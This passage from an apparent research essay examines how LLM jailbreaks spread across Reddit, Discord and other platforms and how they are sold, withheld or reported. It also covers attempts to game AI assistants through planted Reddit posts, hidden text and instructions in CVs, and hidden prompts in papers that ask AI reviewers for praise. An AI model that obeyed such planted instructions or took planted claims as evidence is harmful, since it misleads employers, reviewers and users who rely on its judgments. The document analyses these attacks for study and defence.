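"First" here means first among the sources that Shen and colleagues followed. They did not track Twitter, where many people in the interview study exchanged ideas, so some jailbreaks probably circulated there before anyone posted them on Reddit.

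Families that began on Discord took longer to spread. One took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments asking members not to repost prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. A company can't easily patch a jailbreak it hasn't seen. In this case secrecy lasted a few months at most, but an average based only on prompts that leaked will understate how long Discord users can keep one private.

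Creators also keep some tactics in closed groups, mostly to hide them from rivals who want the same viewers, while jailbreakers hide theirs from the company. Creators depend on their tactics for income, but the jailbreakers in the interviews mostly wanted amusement, recognition or a way to make a point. In both groups, a small, persistent minority does a disproportionate share of the work.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, the websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues explain that users had started to package jailbreaks with models and publish them as services on the websites, while using Reddit and Discord more for promotion. Visitors to such a site can use a jailbreak without copying a prompt or knowing how it works.

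All the website jailbreaks from September onwards came from one site, FlowGPT, because the other two websites provided no prompts after June. Three of the six Discord servers provided nothing after September, and the researchers stopped collecting from Reddit at the end of November. FlowGPT clearly became a major source, but some of the shift in percentages may have come from other sources dropping out of the data.

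### What people type, as opposed to what they post

A prompt's presence on a public forum doesn't show how many people use it. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines actual use in 2.2 million conversations from public datasets. Most were ordinary chats, but some came from events at the hacking convention DEF CON where people tried to break models.

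The study counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software classified the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the assistant's replies were toxic too. By this measure, about 5% of the conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded. The measure is too crude to show how common jailbreaking is. It would count a user who swears at a chatbot and gets an equally rude reply as a successful jailbreak, and it would miss someone who politely obtains instructions for a crime.

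The main finding of Creo and colleagues is that the jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversations, with very little difference on measures such as length, range of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. The biggest difference was in length, but a message from a successful attempt would be longer than an ordinary one only about 60% of the time. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that published jailbreaks were on average 1.5 times as long as other published prompts. Both findings could be right, because people publish the prompts they have worked on, while most users who run into a refusal probably type a sentence or two of their own.

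Creo and colleagues conclude that the limits of human ingenuity restrict jailbreaks in practice, and they doubt that attackers and defenders are in an endless arms race. In the largest dataset that included dates, users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, but the assistant's replies became less toxic after a change in mid-2023, which they attribute to model updates.

The evidence for a ceiling is weaker, because the complexity of a prompt's text doesn't show how clever the idea behind it is. A community may take months to find a short prompt that works, and anyone can then copy it in seconds. The researchers partly recognise this when they warn that ordinary users might replicate sophisticated jailbreaks developed by experts. They suggest that publishing such work could upset the balance they observed.

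### Measurements since 2023

The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected are now mainly of historical interest. About 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had blocked many of them by the end of the study. On the model's November 2023 version, 71% of the prompts tested had an attack success rate below 10%. The most widespread family of prompts also stopped spreading after October. The way prompts move between platforms may have changed too.

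For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected a newer set of prompts with software that searched online communities between January and May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198.

| Where the jailbreaks came from | Shen and colleagues, Dec 2022 to Dec 2023 | Gasmi and colleagues, Jan to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33%) | 85 (43%) |
| Reddit | 425 (30%) | 62 (31%) |
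| Websites that collect prompts | 509 (36%) | not listed as a source |
| GitHub | not listed as a source | 36 (18%) |
| Security forums | not listed as a source | 15 (8%) |

The second study didn't monitor sites like FlowGPT, so Discord's larger share in 2025 doesn't show that jailbreakers moved back there from the websites. If only Discord and Reddit are counted, Discord's share is 52% in the first study and 58% in the second, a small change given how differently the researchers chose their sources. The 2025 study did monitor X (formerly Twitter), but none of its 198 prompts came from there. The discussion may have moved elsewhere since the interviews, or the software may have been bad at finding it.

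Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as where people devise and refine jailbreaks before these move to slower platforms. Their data can't confirm this, because they collected a single snapshot and did not follow prompts from one platform to another. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak's journey shows a hypothetical example. The study therefore has no measurement to compare with the 23-day lag from 2023.

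They also tested the prompts, in many altered versions, on nine commercial models. About 2% of attempts succeeded. Prompts from Discord succeeded somewhat more often (2.8%) than those from Reddit (2.1%) or GitHub (1.3%), which the researchers attribute to Discord's fast, collaborative conversations. However, they did not measure collaboration, and the differences between platforms are small by their own standard. The paper's analysis of risk scores also includes success rates of 11% and 17%, which are hard to reconcile with the overall 2%.

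Gasmi and colleagues scored each jailbreak from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to its potential harm, its sophistication and how widely a community had adopted it. None scored above 47, and the researchers infer that people keep the most serious jailbreaks private. That may be true, but a search of public forums can't establish it. The scale would also underrate a private jailbreak, because one that nobody had shared would score 66 even with full marks for harm and sophistication, just below the threshold for high risk.

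*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts to study how cybercriminals were taking up AI. The researchers found a lot of interest, but little evidence that AI had helped unskilled people become capable hackers. Most of those who used AI already had some skill and chose mainstream products, usually for routine programming. The researchers believe that the safeguards on these products were having a real effect.

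They also think that others have overstated how much jailbroken models teach people to hack. Newcomers to these forums want company and a sense of belonging as much as technical knowledge, and a chatbot supplies only the knowledge. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had similar reasons for spending their evenings in group chats. People who only want the answers need a community less. By September 2026 they could subscribe to an uncensored AI service, which *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

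## Gaming assistants that recommend, rank and screen

Unlike jailbreakers, who want an assistant to do something for them, a company that sells supplements wants ChatGPT to recommend its brand when a stranger asks. Job applicants and researchers can be in a similar position, because an assistant may read their CV or paper on someone else's behalf. Companies, applicants and researchers can all influence the assistant through text it will read, without typing anything into it themselves.

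People who game these assistants resemble YouTube creators more closely than jailbreakers do. A recommendation brings them money, an interview or a publication, and more people want these than can get them. When a tactic seems to work, competitors copy it and consultants start selling it.

The assistant's weakness is much the same in each case. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to judge as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone who controls part of the material can plant false evidence in it, such as a claim to a skill they don't have. They can also plant an instruction addressed to the model, which security researchers call an indirect prompt injection.

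### Sellers on Reddit

In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them as grey-market treatments. The moderators believed that sellers were flooding the forum with posts so that AI assistants would pick them up.

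One moderator, quoted in Slashdot's summary of the report, described how agencies do this. They work out which kinds of question AI search favours and post a broad one, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Ordinary members join in because they have opinions on it, and the agency then slips brand names into the discussion. Its accounts are hard to spot because they have normal posting histories. Some agencies pay real people to post, or run communities that reward members for posting, much as engagement pods do.

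This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence AI answers, though the moderators have to guess who is behind a given account. It is weaker evidence that these attempts change the answers.

### How a page gets into an answer

An assistant with web search first decides whether to search. If it does, it rewrites the user's question as search queries, retrieves pages, ranks them and passes the best ones to the model, which writes an answer that cites some of them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies and points out that a change to a page can help at one of these steps and hurt at another.

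Marketers call their version of this practice generative engine optimization, or GEO. Both the term and the field's best-known claim, that a website can raise its visibility by up to 40%, come from *GEO* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023). Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and rewrote one of them in various ways. They measured visibility mainly as a page's share of the words in the answer, with earlier words counting for more. Adding quotations to a page raised its average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%.

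The rewritten page was always one of the five, so the experiment couldn't show whether rewriting helps a page get found. A page that turns up for one question in fifty gains little from a bigger share of that one answer. The five shares also had to add up to 100%, so a page could gain only if others lost. With one technique, adding citations, pages ranked fifth gained 115% and top-ranked pages lost 30%.

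*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto et al., 2025) tested such techniques with several competing pages using them at once. Most had very little effect, and the overall gains shrank as more pages adopted the techniques. Traditional search engine optimisation, which moves a page up the list of sources the model reads, worked considerably better.

### Testing the advice that agencies sell

Agencies commonly tell website owners to add a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box, information about the author and markup that labels the content for software. In *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tested this advice on 158,099 answers collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Most of the questions were about American home internet. They compared pages first across all websites, then only within the same website.

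| Practice | Difference in citations, across websites | Difference in citations, within a website |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author information | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Markup for software | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences across websites were statistically significant, but none of those within a website were. Popular websites are more likely to use these practices, and assistants cite popular websites more often anyway. For example, 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had a list of frequently asked questions, compared with 23% on the least-cited quarter. An agency that looks only at the first column will sincerely believe that its advice works. Gielen's chart of YouTube video lengths could mislead people in the same way.

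The second column is limited too, because comparing a website's own pages would not reveal whether a practice improved the standing of the whole website.

A page whose best paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to the questions people ask received about 15% more citations than others on its website. But page features together explained only 2.8% of the differences in how often ChatGPT cited pages of the same website, while its search step explained 32%. ChatGPT writes new search queries for every answer, and the pages it favours change within weeks, so what a marketer works out in July may be out of date by September. Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies' APIs, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

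### Experiments with planted text

Posting on Reddit may be a more effective way to influence AI search than redesigning a website, because AI search relies heavily on Reddit. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) found that sites made up of users' posts supplied 17% to 23% of the URLs retrieved by three automated research tools. Reddit accounted for more than half of those URLs.

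404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that when the researchers added promotional text to copies of Reddit comments, as few as 13 words could change an AI search tool's answer. The tools recommended a particular restaurant and a dating app that didn't exist, and linked to the doctored threads. Text that closely resembled the user's question was especially effective, which fits Chen and Koudas's finding about matching.

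The researchers didn't want to pollute the real Reddit, so they inserted the text as the tools retrieved it, which gave moderators no chance to delete it. The test also started with threads that the tools had already found, so it has the same gap as the 2023 experiment.

Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, told BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain that companies could sway AI answers with a blog post on their own website. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recounts testing this on the live web by publishing an invented ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact.

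Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival ranking, but the assistant still named Germain as champion, probably because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the original claim by then.

The amount of competing text could explain why the two attempts had different results. Presumably nobody had written about this contest before Germain invented it, so one page supplied all the evidence. Notopoulos had one established rival and lost, and someone selling a popular peptide has far more rivals. Hardt and colleagues found something similar in training data, where a small group could steer a model if its signal was rare.

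A planted claim can change AI answers to obscure questions, and experiments show it can also do so once the software has found the page. In crowded markets, people believe the tactics work, but mostly without proof. Martinez found no technique that had a stable effect across products on whether the software finds a page.

### What search companies forbid

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover the AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the clarification added no new rules. Google now lists attempts to manipulate those answers as a form of spam, alongside older offences such as hidden text and pages stuffed with keywords. It can rank offending sites lower or remove them from results. Montti's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (2026) reports that Google expanded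 its guidelines on spam in users' posts in October.

Google still has trouble telling genuine participation from imitation. Tingwei Zhang, one of the researchers who tested planted Reddit comments, told 404 Media that such a comment is hard to distinguish from a real user's.

Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first, but this tactic seems to be losing its value. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that the summaries at the top of Google's results now cite these lists 38% less. Of the AI answers that do cite one, 83% don't mention the company that wrote it, so some companies may be helping an assistant recommend their competitors. Google's policy might explain the fall in citations, but the timing alone can't establish that.

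Gaming assistants also causes problems for other people. Members of r/biohackers can't start threads about peptides, and a moderator worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong. Readers of AI answers may also get worse sources. *GEO-Flag* (2026) estimates that more than 65% of the links cited on pages that seem optimised for AI search are hard to verify.

### Hidden text in CVs

Many employers use software to sort applications. It extracts the text from a CV and may pass all of it to a language model, including any keywords or instructions the applicant has hidden in white or tiny letters.

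*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many do this. Its detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 CVs, about 1%. The CVs came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research and now uses the paper's detectors in its products.

Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative estimate. But about 14% of the flagged CVs were probably flagged by mistake, because they contained stray watermarks or decorative text that matched the background. The researchers also checked 100 CVs that had passed both of their detectors and found nothing hidden. A sample that small could easily miss hidden content in 2% of such CVs, so the true rate might be several times higher than 1%.

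More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden information, most often lists of skills. Based on the researchers' percentages, only about 140 contained an instruction to the software, or one in 1,400 of all the CVs studied. Stories about applicants who order the AI to hire them describe a very rare version of an old trick. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, when simpler software searched CVs for particular words.

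#### How the tip spread

In the longer-running of the two datasets, 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs contained hidden text between late 2019 and late 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The increase over the past one to two years that Zhang and colleagues report in their summary appears only in the other dataset, in the estimated number of CVs with hidden text. That number grew because there were more applications.

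The researchers suggest that publicity caused the rise. In March 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could mislead Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and applicants soon adopted the idea. Zhang and colleagues note that people discuss these techniques in online forums and career advice communities. Unlike Shen and colleagues, who traced jailbreaks from post to post, they did not trace the tip, so how it spread is unknown. The instructions do look like tips people share. All were readable sentences, about 60% combined several well-known tricks, and none used the near-gibberish strings that researchers generate by computer to attack a particular model.

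#### Does it work?

None of this research shows that hidden text gets applicants more interviews. Zhang and colleagues had no record of what happened to the applicants, and they chose not to test hidden text on working systems because that might have harmed someone. Barach (2026) warns in *ResumeShield* that a naively built screener will obey a hidden instruction, but employers' systems may not be built that way. Many first sort a CV into fields such as education and skills, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this step drops a hidden command but keeps a false skill. If so, hidden keywords are more likely to work than hidden commands, but a candidate could list the same keywords in visible text.

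Applicants can't easily tell whether the trick works. A marketer can ask ChatGPT a question and see whether the brand appears, but a rejected applicant rarely learns why, and one who gets an interview might have got it without the trick. Because the trick also takes only a minute, people can keep believing in it, as they do with folk theories about feeds.

Detection also costs little. The researchers' main detector compares the text in the file with how it looks on the page, and could check all of their nearly 200,000 CVs for about $20. But it flags some innocent applicants, whom an employer might reject without looking. Use of the trick has declined since 2024. Zhang and colleagues think applicants have become more cautious as employers learn about it, though the tip may also just have gone out of fashion.

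### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences now ask an AI assistant for help, with or without permission. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for more and counted 18 such papers. Most of the instructions asked for a positive review or told the model to recommend acceptance.

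The true number could be much higher. Authors can hide an instruction in the version they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly, so Lin probably found only the papers whose authors carelessly left it in.

Seventeen of the 18 papers shared their exact wording with at least one other, and seven used the same two sentences. Lin infers that authors copied the idea from one another. That is probably right, but Lin found the papers by searching for particular phrases, which would miss anyone who wrote their own. Three papers used a long template with instructions for the model to call any weaknesses minor and easy to fix. The phrasing resembles an attack researchers tested in 2024, so the template may have come from a paper written to warn about that attack.

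#### Whether the instructions change reviews

Planted text can sway AI reviewers under test conditions. Lin cites experiments in which it raised their average score from 5.34 to 7.99. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes another experiment, in which carefully written hidden text reliably changed the tone of reviews by four commercial models.

The wording that authors actually shared has done less well in tests. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) tried one of the instructions found on arXiv. The model included negatives despite the instruction to leave them out. Its review was positive, but it also wrote a positive review without the instruction. When Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism, hidden instructions made no difference. These were small tests, and a different model or reviewer request could change the result. None of the experiments shows that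 any of the 18 papers got a better review.

An author would have trouble learning this from experience, because someone who gets a flattering review can't tell whether the reviewer used AI, whether the AI read the instruction, or whether the reviewer liked the paper.

#### The trap defence

Some authors called the practice inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Another said the instruction was meant to catch lazy reviewers. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this account the instruction could affect only reviewers who broke the rules, and the author was helping to enforce them.

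Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the person who set it. To catch students using AI, teachers sometimes hide a request in the assignment to mention Frankenstein and a banana. A student who hands in an essay with both reveals that they used AI and gains nothing. The instructions in the papers asked for praise, which wouldn't expose anyone, since honest reviewers praise papers too.

The reply plausibly explains the wording. An author could sincerely have wanted to punish lazy reviewers and copied a bad template without thinking, and Lin allows for motives from naive copying to calculated manipulation. But if the trap had worked, the author would have had to report a favourable review of their own paper. Lin classes this as a questionable research practice, a category below fraud that doesn't require proof of intent.

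#### Rules for authors and reviewers

When the papers came to light, publishers had different rules on using AI in peer review. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Among 100 leading medical journals, 46% banned it, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began running AI reviews itself with its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, where every paper received one in addition to its human reviews. The AI review gives no score, and people make the final decision, so an author has less to gain by influencing it. The policy also weakens the trap defence, because an instruction hidden in a paper would now reach an AI reviewer that the conference had authorised.

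Lin wants journals to screen submissions by comparing a file's text with an image of the page, much as hireEZ does with CVs. Journals could also set the neutral kind of trap themselves, by hiding a request that an AI leave a harmless mark in any review it writes.

Screening for hidden text won't stop authors from changing the visible text to wording that AI reviewers score highly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. An author who rewrites a paper this way may only be trying to write clearly, and a conference could hardly forbid that.

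## Publishing, selling, withholding and reporting exploits

A job applicant who hides keywords in a CV gains by using the trick. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can also gain by publishing it, keeping it secret, selling it or reporting it to the company. Choosing one of these can reduce the gain from another. Few people will pay for a jailbreak they can read on Reddit, and one the company knows about may soon stop working.

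### What each choice pays

Publishing an exploit brings recognition, one of the few rewards available to the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. It also attracts users, who adapt the exploit and report where it works. The company can read the post too and patch the exploit. A fast patch is a bigger problem for people who want to use the jailbreak than for its discoverer, who keeps the credit.

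Much of the harm from exploits falls on people outside these communities. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks.

Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret can use it until the company notices or another person finds it. Keeping it from other users doesn't hide it from the company. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which lets it study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Telling friends adds the risk of a leak. If each person who knows the exploit has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, a group of ten has a 55% chance of keeping it secret for six months, and a group of 50 has about a 5% chance.

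A prompt is awkward to sell because buyers can't tell whether it works until they have seen it, and then they can copy it without paying. Sellers can avoid this problem by charging for access to a service and keeping the prompt secret.

Reporting an exploit gives the company a chance to fix the problem and may earn the discoverer a reward, called a bounty. How much the discoverer benefits also depends on whether the company lets them talk about the exploit afterwards.

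The incentives to publish, sell, withhold or report an exploit change as jailbreaks get harder to find. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK government's AI Security Institute could still break every leading model, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. When a replacement takes a day's work rather than ten minutes, people lose more by publishing an exploit and have more reason to keep it, sell it or ask for a reward.

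Whether the company can patch the model also matters. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download, and offered $500,000 in a challenge to find new risks in them. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately. OpenAI can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so there was little risk that publishing the jailbreak would lead to a patch that stopped it working, and reporting it privately would have done little to protect anyone.

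### Where people went after Reddit's ban

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with over 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as the jailbreak forum that Shen and colleagues studied in 2023. The technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with normal use of the site. One user complained that Reddit gave no warning. Others guessed that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with AI companies, but offered no evidence.

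X was tightening its rules at the same time. From January 15, 2026, its terms banned jailbreaking and other prompting meant to override safety controls, and X could close the accounts of people who broke them.

Displaced Reddit users soon filled Discord servers, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a firm that tracks online threats, later explained in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people find jailbreaking tactics on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on Telegram. They advertise on X, with links to the places where the work happens.

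This doesn't show that the ban created the arrangement. Discord was already the largest source of the jailbreaks that Gasmi and colleagues collected in early 2025, and its users had asked one another to keep prompts off public sites as early as 2023. Aliapoulios also calls the description of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". But if that description is right, X's new terms had not driven the promoters away.

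The ban made publishing less rewarding by removing a large audience, and it probably made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find. It also made jailbreaks harder to monitor for AI companies, which had been able to read the Reddit forum as easily as anyone else. A company now has to find the right Discord server and get in before it can patch what members share there.

### Selling jailbreaks and selling models without safeguards

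Two security firms saw signs of a trade in jailbreaks in 2026. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes offers on Telegram for jailbreaks of Claude models. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, found jailbreak activity in forums, private messages and marketplace-style conversations between July 2025 and July 2026. Both firms sell information about threats, so they have a commercial reason to find many threats, though Stevens concedes that many of the older prompts in circulation didn't work.

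An offer to sell a jailbreak doesn't show that the jailbreak works or that anyone has bought it. If someone sells jailbroken access as a service, the AI company can end that service overnight with a patch.

Some sellers avoid that risk by using a model without safeguards. Researchers at the security company Sophos discovered the uncensored service that Markovic reported in September 2026 through an advertisement on a hacking forum. Subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month in the advertisement, but $22 to about $47 on the service's own website. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

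The service produced code when Sophos asked for malicious software, but the researchers didn't run it to see whether it worked. Subscribers may be paying mainly for convenience, since people with some technical skill can run a free model themselves. If free models become good enough for what criminals want, jailbreaks of ChatGPT and Claude will be worth less to them. A jailbreak should keep its price if the protected model can do something the free ones can't.

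### What companies offer for a report

Most jailbreak bounties are for universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of forbidden behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all five biological safety questions. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a continuing private programme. Someone selling subscriptions at $35 a month would need more than 1,400 monthly payments to take in as much, before paying for computers.

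Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited people to attack safety classifiers that the company had not yet released. Reporting a jailbreak is an easy choice in that case, because a jailbreak for an unreleased system has few buyers and attracts little attention.

The main drawback is secrecy. OpenAI requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer and finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's programme for biological and other weapons, which forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Participants who accept these terms are paid but lose the recognition that many jailbreakers want most. The terms may also stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

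People outside these programmes often have nowhere to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two AI safety researchers, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security faults. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Testing for dangerous answers can also break a company's terms of use, so someone who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation.

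Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a record that they knew of a danger could help people sue them. Some legal scholarship supports this idea, but it doesn't show why any particular report went unanswered. Outsiders can't tell from a lack of response whether a company is avoiding liability or its safety team is overworked.

### Fable 5 and two different reports

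Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A small number of trusted organisations used the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to defend computer systems. Before the launch, outside organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

#### Pliny's public claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, along with what they said was the system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce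 something truly dangerous.

The first of these objections is plausible, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model and a user might mistake that model's answer for Fable 5's. Readers of the screenshots couldn't check which model had answered, and Anthropic had an interest in denying a jailbreak in launch week. The denial didn't settle the matter in public, and *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the widely read blog Schneier on Security, treated the bypass as a fact.

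#### Amazon's private report

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had separately found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software faults after it refused their first request. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a fault. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on the night of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

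On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

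Anthropic argued that the faults were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the problem as isolated. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, White House adviser David Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and return Fable to general release.

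Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report after Anthropic asked her to. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the requests as ordinary defensive work and argued that Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals demanded an end to the order in an open letter. The signatories listed in Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) include Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. According to CyberScoop, the signatories considered models of this class good at finding and exploiting faults but "not uniquely good".

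The letter is better evidence of the harm of losing the model than of what Amazon found. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and had received it from Anthropic. But later tests supported this reading of the findings. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same faults, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also ran these tests itself, though it was working with Amazon and the government at the time.

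#### The return and its false alarms

The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Moussouris had predicted this in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, arguing that the new safeguards slow down people who repair software, while attackers can turn to other models. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that Reddit users also complained about filters blocking many ordinary programming tasks. People who had a request blocked are more likely to post than people who didn't, so the complaints don't show how often it happened, but Anthropic's admission confirms that such blocking increased.

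Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that after an update to reduce false alarms, about 85% fewer biology questions sent users to a weaker model. The update didn't cover the cybersecurity classifier that programmers were complaining about.

#### Pliny waits

On July 24 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided to withhold it for a disclosure period, the time a discoverer gives a company to fix a fault before publishing. Pliny could get attention from the claim immediately and still publish later. Waiting also protected the public if the jailbreak was real, but it meant other people couldn't check the technique.

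In June, a report about one narrow technique had led to the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users. That may have made Pliny more cautious, but Pliny may have waited for other reasons, such as the greater danger of a universal jailbreak.

Pliny's public post in June had led to an argument, whereas Amazon's private report led to a government order. The difference probably had more to do with who was reporting, and to whom, than with the quality of the evidence. Unlike most hobbyists, a large company can telephone the White House. Reporting to a government has become another option for those with such access, though a company could misuse it against a competitor.

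### A scale for rating jailbreaks

After the order, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones need urgent action. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a technique on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
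| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single software fault | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

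The four scores add up to a provisional level, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0, no matter how public it is. Capability gain is measured against the tools available at the time, so a rating can fall as other tools catch up. The draft illustrates this with the software vulnerability Log4Shell.

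By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would probably rate 0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Outsiders have reason to check the scale carefully, since Anthropic helped write it and it would give such a low rating to the jailbreak that shut down Anthropic's product. But it is still sensible to measure a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools.

#### What the discoverability score encourages

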